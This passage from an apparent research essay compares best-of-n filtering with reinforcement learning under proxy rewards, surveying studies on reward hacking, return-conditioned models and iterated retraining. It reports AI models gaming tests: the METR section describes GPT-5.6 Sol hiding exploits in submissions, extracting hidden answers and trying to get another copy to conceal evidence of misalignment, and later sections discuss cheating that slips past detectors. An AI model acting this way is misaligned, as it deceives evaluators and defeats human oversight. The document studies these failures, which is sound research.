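- a person's click of approval or disapproval;
- the judgement that a whole research group would reach about an answer with unlimited time and assistance.

The experiment covers the difference between the reward model's score and human approval, but he was worried about the difference between approval and the research group's considered judgement. His argument for filtering began with the claim that raters approve of convincing confabulations. A gold model trained on such approval would score them highly too, so the experiment can't show whether training produces more of them than filtering does at the same score. Gao and colleagues note the same limitation and give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball.

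The proxy also stayed fixed throughout, whereas a developer can collect new judgements during training. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to this case by assuming that k successive reward models each cover a distance of d/k and that α and β stay the same. The total is then

V = d(α − β·log d + β·log k),

and the peak is k times as high and k times as far away. This can hold only up to some limit, as they point out, and they did not test it.

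### Later comparisons

Few studies since then have run both methods against the same proxy and checked the results independently. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares reward hacking through training, selection and prompts, but its numbers come from specified distributions and it reports no new experiments with language models.

Most recent experiments test one method at a time:

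- In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on medical questions with a weak grader improved on a separate benchmark until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader it was still improving at the end.
- In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which applied filtering to models that control robots, a larger n increasingly favoured actions with scores that were too optimistic.
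- In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a second model chose among an agent's possible actions at each turn. A judge found reward hacking in only 17 of 2,300 successful attempts, and filtering did not make it significantly more common.

These results show that either method may or may not fail, depending on the proxy and the task. They can't rank the two.

Other studies compare the methods by score alone, without measuring how well the high-scoring outputs meet the underlying goal. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that an early checkpoint would need between a million and 100 million samples to match the best scores of later checkpoints, compared with 100 to 1,000 samples reported for mathematics. The estimate extends straight-line fits far beyond the data.

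### Images that people judged

The closest recent comparison, Bhatnagar's *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), uses image models. It compares filtering the outputs of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by their GenEval reward with using a version of the model that other researchers had trained on that reward with reinforcement learning. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether an image has the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. The table covers 258 new prompts and counts an image as correct if two other automatic judges both accept it.

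| How the image was obtained | Correct images |
|---|---|
| One image from the base model | 27.2% |
| Best-of-16, chosen by the training reward | 43.2% |
| Best-of-16, chosen by a separate vision-language model | 46.0% |
| One image from the trained model | 54.6% |
| Best-of-16, chosen by a perfect picker | 67.0% |

Training on the reward therefore gave better results than filtering with it, at least with 16 samples. The base model had often drawn a correct image, but a wrong one received the highest reward. Such errors may have affected training less because the model learned from many prompts, and a detector's mistake about one image doesn't necessarily teach the model a general habit.

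The result was different for prompts asking for written text in the image. Other researchers had trained another version of the model with a text-recognition reward. When Bhatnagar filtered by that reward, the base model needed about six samples to match a single image from the trained version.

The first result also depends partly on the judge. Bhatnagar asked people to label images for 398 prompts, using one image from the trained model and the best of 16 base images as chosen by the vision-language model. People labeled 75.9% of the trained model's images correct and 70.4% of the filtered ones, a gap of 5.5 points. On the same images, the gap was 10.8 points with an automatic judge similar to the training reward, while filtering led by 0.5 points with a judge similar to the filter's selection model.

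The detector-based judge wrongly rejected a larger share of the correct filtered images than of the correct trained ones. The vision-language judge accepted 34.7% of the wrong filtered images but only 18.8% of the wrong trained ones, because the filter had already picked images that a similar model would wrongly accept. Gao and colleagues' gold model could introduce a similar bias, but they used one proxy for both methods, so it is harder to say which method the bias would favour.

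Almost all of the gap that humans measured came from prompts that specify a position, such as one object to the left of another. On those prompts, the trained model beat filtering by 37 points in the first human check. The base model rarely drew the right layout, so the filter had few correct images to choose from. On the other prompts, filtering did as well as the trained model or slightly better.

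Bhatnagar also tested whether training had only reweighted the base model's images. If it had raised the weight of images that the reward accepts by a fixed factor, the odds of a correct image should have risen by a similar factor on every prompt. The odds rose about sixfold on average, but the increase varied between prompts, and sampling noise can't explain 69% of that variation. So the trained model seems to have changed in ways that a filter does not reproduce, and on position prompts the change was an improvement.

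### Programs and answers that software can check

Checking programs or mathematical answers automatically avoids relying on anyone's approval. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models with GRPO, rewarding programs that passed a set of about three tests per task. A second set of about 105 tests per task showed which rewarded programs might be wrong.

Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how often programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This failure rate predicted where training would reward faulty programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The share of rewarded programs that were faulty did not grow over 400 training steps. Zhang also used the original tests to filter new samples from three untrained models. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the wrong output was at least as common among these filtered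 samples as among the programs that training rewarded.

Here training made much the same mistakes as filtering, even without a KL penalty. This is less surprising given that every passing program gets the same reward, so the reward does not favor a wrong passing program over a right one for the same task. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang does not claim that the result extends to larger models or longer training. The extra tests were also an imperfect measure of V. In the main model's runs, only 48% of the apparent errors were confirmed as wrong code.

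Training did more damage when the proxy was a language model's judgment. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model judge its own answers to grade-school math problems without seeing the correct answers, and trained it to produce answers it would accept. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

Zhou's figures imply that about 28% of accepted answers were correct before training and about 21% were correct afterwards. A filter would have left this share unchanged on each question, so the drop suggests causal failure. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the figures pool many questions and training may have produced more accepted answers to hard questions.

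Filtering also raised the proxy score much more than the true success rate. Zhou drew 16 answers to each programming problem from a small model and kept the one the model itself rated highest. The gap between the model's approval rate and the true success rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the success rate rose only from 27% to 29%. The tasks and model sizes differ from those in the training experiment, so comparing the two gaps does not show which method is worse.

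When Zhou repeated the training with a Gemma model, the model learned to produce more convincing errors in three of five runs, so a developer who tests one training run may learn little about the next. Filtering, by contrast, gave similar gaps across random seeds.

Combining judges did not solve the problem either, although it had for Coste and colleagues. Zhou trained a model to satisfy judges from three different families at once. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and true accuracy did not improve. These judges tended to accept the same wrong answers, whereas Coste and colleagues' reward models disagreed about the answers that exploited any one of them.

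It helped to make the judge work out its own answer before comparing it with the model's. In training on the mathematics problems, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. In best-of-16 on the programming problems, making a larger judge commit to its own solution before judging cut the gap from 38 to 23 points. But with the smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the same change widened the gap from 59 to 64 points.

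## Procedures that resemble filtering but act on the score

Filtering and training were easy to tell apart in the experiments above. The distinction is harder to draw when a developer prompts a model for a high score, retrains it on outputs that passed a filter, or filters the work of an agent that can access its own scorer. In each case the developer seems only to observe the score, but the filter's guarantee that the average V at each score stays the same may no longer hold, or may no longer be of much use.

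### Asking for a high score

Some reinforcement learning methods train a model on records of past episodes to predict which action was taken, given the situation and the return (the total reward that followed). To use the model, one enters a high return and takes the action it predicts. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer (2021).

Suppose a safe action always returns 5, while a risky one returns 10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise. The records contain both actions equally often. Only the risky action has ever returned 10, so a model asked for a return of 10 always chooses it. Its average return is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, compared with −1.5 in the records and 5 for always choosing the safe action.

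A filter that keeps the episodes with a return of 10 also keeps nothing but gambles. However, those gambles have already paid off, so they average 10. The model copies the action and then has to take whatever outcome comes next. For a single action a, the average value of the goal is

- Filter: Σₐ P(a | U = u)·E[V | a, U = u]
- Model asked for u: Σₐ P(a | U = u)·E[V | a]

The two are equal if the score provides no further information about V once the action is known. In the gamble, the score is the outcome itself, so they differ by 18.

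Filtering real gambles also means playing the losing ones. It takes 20 episodes on average to get a return of 10, and together those episodes lose 30. Filtering produces a net gain only if the discarded episodes have no real losses, as with simulations or draft answers.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give a similar example, in which one action always gives a reward of 1 and another sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. A model asked for a return of 1 takes the second action a third of the time, however much data it learns from. They also trained a Decision Transformer to play a version of the puzzle game 2048 where the goal was to make a 128 tile. It won at most 57% of games, and training on all 5 million frames instead of 5% of them did not help.

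"You Can't Count on Luck" proves that a perfectly trained model can reliably reach a goal only if conditioning on that goal leaves the environment's behaviour unchanged. A return of 10 fails this condition, because the gamble always pays off in the episodes that returned 10. The paper's method, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups that do not depend on luck, then replaces each episode's return with its group's average. In the gamble, every risky episode would count as −8 and every safe one as 5, so a model asked for 5 would play safe. ESPER won 81% of its games of 2048.

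It takes very little luck to cause this problem if the requested return is rare. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove that the average return falls short of the requested one by at most

ε·(1/α + 2)·H².

Here ε is the highest chance that the environment departs from its usual response to an action, α is the share of episodes that had the requested return, and H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. With one step, and with ε and α both at 0.001, the bound is about 1, the whole range of possible rewards. The environment may respond as usual in 999 episodes out of 1,000, but the one episode that reached the requested return may have done so by chance.

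The gamble is consistent with a theorem in Russo (2026), *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, which states that exactly imitating the actions that led to success never lowers a model's chance of success. If success means a return of 10, asking for 10 doubles the chance of success, from 5% to 10%, while the average return falls from −1.5 to −8. "The return was 10" is a proxy for a high average return, and Russo warns that setting a threshold on returns risks this kind of mismatch.

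### Luck and missing knowledge in text

Text generation involves no luck of this sort, because each token the model chooses becomes part of the text that the reward model scores. Russo writes that a policy imitating successful actions "cannot re-create the luck" behind them, but adds that this makes no difference in deterministic settings such as language generation. A model that perfectly predicted text from its score would therefore give the same outputs as a filter. This supports *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, which recommended training a model on rated text and then prompting it with a high rating.

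Noisy human ratings don't change this conclusion if V depends only on the text. Someone who rated the prompted model's answers again would probably give lower ratings than the prompt asked for, but the answers would be as good as those from a filter that used the original ratings.

Luck affects the outcome again when a model acts on something outside the text, because a model that negotiates with a customer or runs a search cannot choose the reply. A model trained on records of successful negotiations may copy an aggressive opening offer that usually fails, because the records include only the customers who accepted.

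Missing knowledge has much the same effect as luck. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, but not told where the prize was, learns that opening either box is always followed by a prize. When it opens a box at random, it still predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. In Pearl's notation,

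P(prize | box 1) = 1, but P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2.

Unlike the expert's choice, the model's own choice is not evidence about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues apply the same reasoning to conditioning on a high return. Choosing the return is itself an action, so a model that treats the chosen return as an observation draws false conclusions about hidden variables.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives an example. A language model that is uncertain who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell", then treats its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author, because people who named an author in its training text usually knew the answer.

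Suppose such a model assigns equal probability to four authors. If a developer prompts it with a top rating, it will probably write more like someone who knows the answer, but it will still be right 25% of the time. A filter with access to the correct answer would find it among 16 samples 99% of the time. The text determines the score here, but the model lacks the knowledge to work out how. If the scorer also lacked that knowledge and preferred confident answers, the filter would have no such advantage.

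### Filtering, retraining and filtering again

A developer can remove these errors by letting the model act, keeping the successful attempts, and training on them. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among random players, two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, because most of those who started with a diamond made a mistake later. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would never make those later mistakes.

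The imitator wins 67% of its games, compared with 37.5% for the random players. If it then learns from its own wins, it starts with a diamond half the time and wins 75%. Each further round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, so the next two rounds bring the win rate to 83% and 90%. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind converges to the best policy.

The same repetition makes selection far stronger than it appears. Best-of-n changes F(u), the fraction of answers that score u or less, to F(u)ⁿ. If a developer retrains the model until it reproduces the winners exactly, a second round of best-of-n raises F(u)ⁿ to the power n again, giving F(u) to the power n². After k rounds the exponent is nᵏ, so

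k rounds of best-of-n with perfect retraining = best-of-nᵏ.

Ten rounds of choosing the best of 4 samples are equivalent to choosing the best of 1,048,576 once. The developer never compares more than four answers at a time, but the final model can be over a million times as likely as the base model to write a given answer. The table uses the earlier example, in which one answer in a million has a flaw that earns it the top score.

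| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent n | Chance that the model writes a flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.0004% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 6% |
| 9 | 262,144 | 23% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 65% |
| 11 | 4,194,304 | 98% |

The flaw has almost no visible effect for most of the process, then comes to dominate within about three rounds. Weaker proxies can fail sooner. Two rounds of best-of-4 reach an n of 16, and performance fell beyond that point in Dubois and colleagues' test with noisy labels.

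With perfect retraining, every round still preserves the average V at each score, so the result is no better or worse than that of a single filter of the same strength. But the developer loses the protection that came from filters being impractical at high n. Real training can approach this strength only if it can find useful features separately, as in the earlier example with four features.

A filter with a fixed threshold behaves differently. After one round of perfect retraining, every answer passes, so further rounds change nothing unless the developer raises the threshold. If success is partly a matter of chance, however, the rounds continue to have an effect. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, analyse this case. For a single decision, let R(a) be the average reward of action a, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each round multiplies the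 probability of an action by its reward and rescales the results to sum to 1. After k rounds,

πₖ(a) is proportional to π₀(a)·R(a)ᵏ.

This is the exponential tilt from KL-regularised training, with log R as the score and β = 1/k. More rounds therefore have the same effect as a weaker KL penalty.

This update avoids the mistake that came from asking for a return of 10 in the gamble. If we rescale the returns so that −10 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, the safe action has an average reward of 0.75 and the risky one 0.1. The model chooses the safe action 88% of the time after one round and 98% after two, and its average return rises from −1.5 to 3.5 and then 4.8.

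Progress can also be very slow. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%, because the successes contain almost the same mixture of actions as the failures. By Brun and Sun's formula, the model would take 230 rounds to reach the point of choosing the better action 99% of the time.

Brun and Sun prove that the process converges to the best policy among those using only actions that the initial model sometimes took. A language model gives every text some probability, so this restriction excludes nothing. The process therefore converges to the text with the highest average reward, and if the reward is a proxy, the proof does not guarantee that this text has a high V.

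### What retraining adds to the filter's choice

Fine-tuning on the best outputs is now routine. Russo calls it a core component of language model post-training, and Lambert gives it its own chapter. But it is equivalent to best-of-nᵏ only if the model learns the distribution of kept outputs and nothing else. In practice, fine-tuning changes weights that also affect answers to other prompts, and it reinforces everything in a kept output, including features the filter didn't measure.

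Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, tested this with a filter that made essentially no mistakes. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included several tests, one of which was wrong. A model could pass the wrong test only by writing a special case for it, which they counted as a hack. The experiment went as follows:

1. They added an instruction telling the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing. With this instruction, 28% of its answers were hacks.
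2. They drew ten answers per problem, selected non-hacks, and used a language model as a judge to remove any remaining hacks. They also inspected the data by hand, which turned up two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 honest answers.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these answers but removed the instruction to pass the tests.
4. They measured how often the new model hacked on other problems from the same set.

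The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original, even though perfect imitation of the 146 answers would have produced no hacks. When Azarbal and colleagues trained on the model's honest answers without removing the instruction, hacking fell, as expected from a filter.

The likely reason is that each answer included the model's reasoning, which the filter had ignored. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong. In one case, the model noticed a wrong test and considered working around it, but wrote the correct function. With the instruction removed, fine-tuning taught the model to think about the tests unprompted, and on new problems these thoughts sometimes led to a hack.

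Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from statistical patterns in text that have no visible connection to the trait. This is thought to require that the model that wrote the text and the model trained on it share the same base. Azarbal and colleagues therefore trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. But in every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation.

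One reader of the post suggested that the filter had removed the problems where hacking was natural, leaving those where the closest thing to hacking was to talk about a hack without carrying it out. Azarbal replied that with ten answers per problem, they could often find an honest one even where hacks were common. Other readers asked for a version trained on the final code without the reasoning, which she agreed would be valuable. Without that version, the role of the reasoning remains a plausible inference.

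The experiment used a small dataset and one kind of task, and it depended on changing the prompt between sampling and training. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. The result still shows that retraining can differ from filtering even when the score is accurate on the training examples. The proxy and the goal agreed completely on the kept answers, so the usual errors in the proxy couldn't have caused the increase.

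Russo proves an identity that could help detect such problems. If we treat a whole answer as one action and imitation is exact, the relative improvement in the success rate equals the chi-squared divergence between the new model and the old one. For example, removing all hacks from a model that is honest 72% of the time would raise its success rate by 39%, and the divergence would be 1/0.72 − 1 = 0.39. Russo suggests using the divergence to estimate the improvement without generating and scoring new outputs. But the identity assumes exact imitation, which failed here, so a developer would have to measure both quantities. If the divergence were much larger than the improvement, the model would probably have learned something that the filter did not select for.

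### Runs that change their own score

A reward model computes its score after the answer is finished, but an agent that writes and runs code may be working on the same computer as the tests, so it can affect the score before any filter is applied. The developer then only observes the scores, but some candidates have already intervened on them.

Suppose an agent tampers with the tests in 2% of its runs, and those runs always pass. On an easy task that it solves honestly 30% of the time, tampered runs make up 6% of the passing runs. On a hard task that it solves honestly 0.5% of the time, they make up 80%. Drawing more runs doesn't change these shares if the score is only pass or fail. If tampering earns a higher score than any honest solution, best-of-100 returns a tampered run 87% of the time.

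The proof that filtering preserves V at each score still holds here, because the tampered runs were part of the base distribution. But it is little help when most of the runs with a passing score are worthless. Garrabrant's test for causal failure, which is to sample instead of intervening, also stops working, because sampling removes the developer's intervention but not the one made by tampering within the run.

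METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

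METR defines cheating as improving one's results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted these runs.

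| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as success corresponds to filtering by the raw score. It gives an estimate more than 20 times as high as METR's usual practice of counting it as failure. Discarding the runs with cheating is not neutral, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as failures is also biased, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

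METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The figures describe a model's measured ability, not the quality of filtered outputs, but they show how much of an agent's apparent success on long tasks can depend on runs of this kind.

An obvious precaution is to copy the finished program to a clean computer and test it there. This would undo any changes the agent had made to the tests, so the score would again depend only on the output. It wouldn't help if the agent had found the expected answer and copied it, because the resulting program works. V may be just as high for someone who only needs a working program, but the result is worthless to METR, which wanted to know whether the model could solve the problem.

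### Accidents and deliberate manipulation

A run can change its score by accident, with nothing in the model aimed at doing so. For example, a program might fill the disk, causing the testing software to crash and record no failures. Such accidents occur at a fixed rate whether or not anyone is filtering. A developer can estimate that rate by inspecting ordinary runs, and best-of-n can make it at most n times higher among the selected runs.

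The rate of deliberate manipulation is harder to estimate because it can depend on the filter. A model that knows how its work will be scored may look for weaknesses it would otherwise ignore. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. If the filter changes the model's behavior, the base distribution is no longer fixed, so measurements from unfiltered runs may not predict what the filter will select. The limit of n times the base rate still holds, but it is not useful for a model that attempts manipulation in every run.

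Deliberate manipulation is adversarial failure in Garrabrant's sense only if the agent has a different aim. The cheating METR describes could come from a model that has learned to pass tests by any means and has no further aim. An adversarial candidate might do excellent work on everything the developer checks, to be chosen for a task where nobody checks. Its score would be accurate for the work it had done, so preventing test tampering would not help.

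Adding a detector to the filter reduces cheating but also selects for whatever the detector misses. In the hard task above, 0.5% of runs were honest solutions and 2% were tampered with. Suppose a detector catches nine in ten of the tampered runs, leaving 0.2% of all runs. Then 29% of the runs that pass both the tests and the detector are tampered with.

If the developer then retrains the model on the runs that passed, the result depends on why the detector missed some of the tampering. If it misses one tampering run in ten at random, it will catch most of the new model's tampering. If it always misses a particular kind of tampering, perfect retraining will raise the true tampering rate from 2% to 29% of runs, while the detected rate falls from 1.8% to zero.

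METR raises the same concern about future models. It found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. It also credited OpenAI with not training the model against its written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions. METR might worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.
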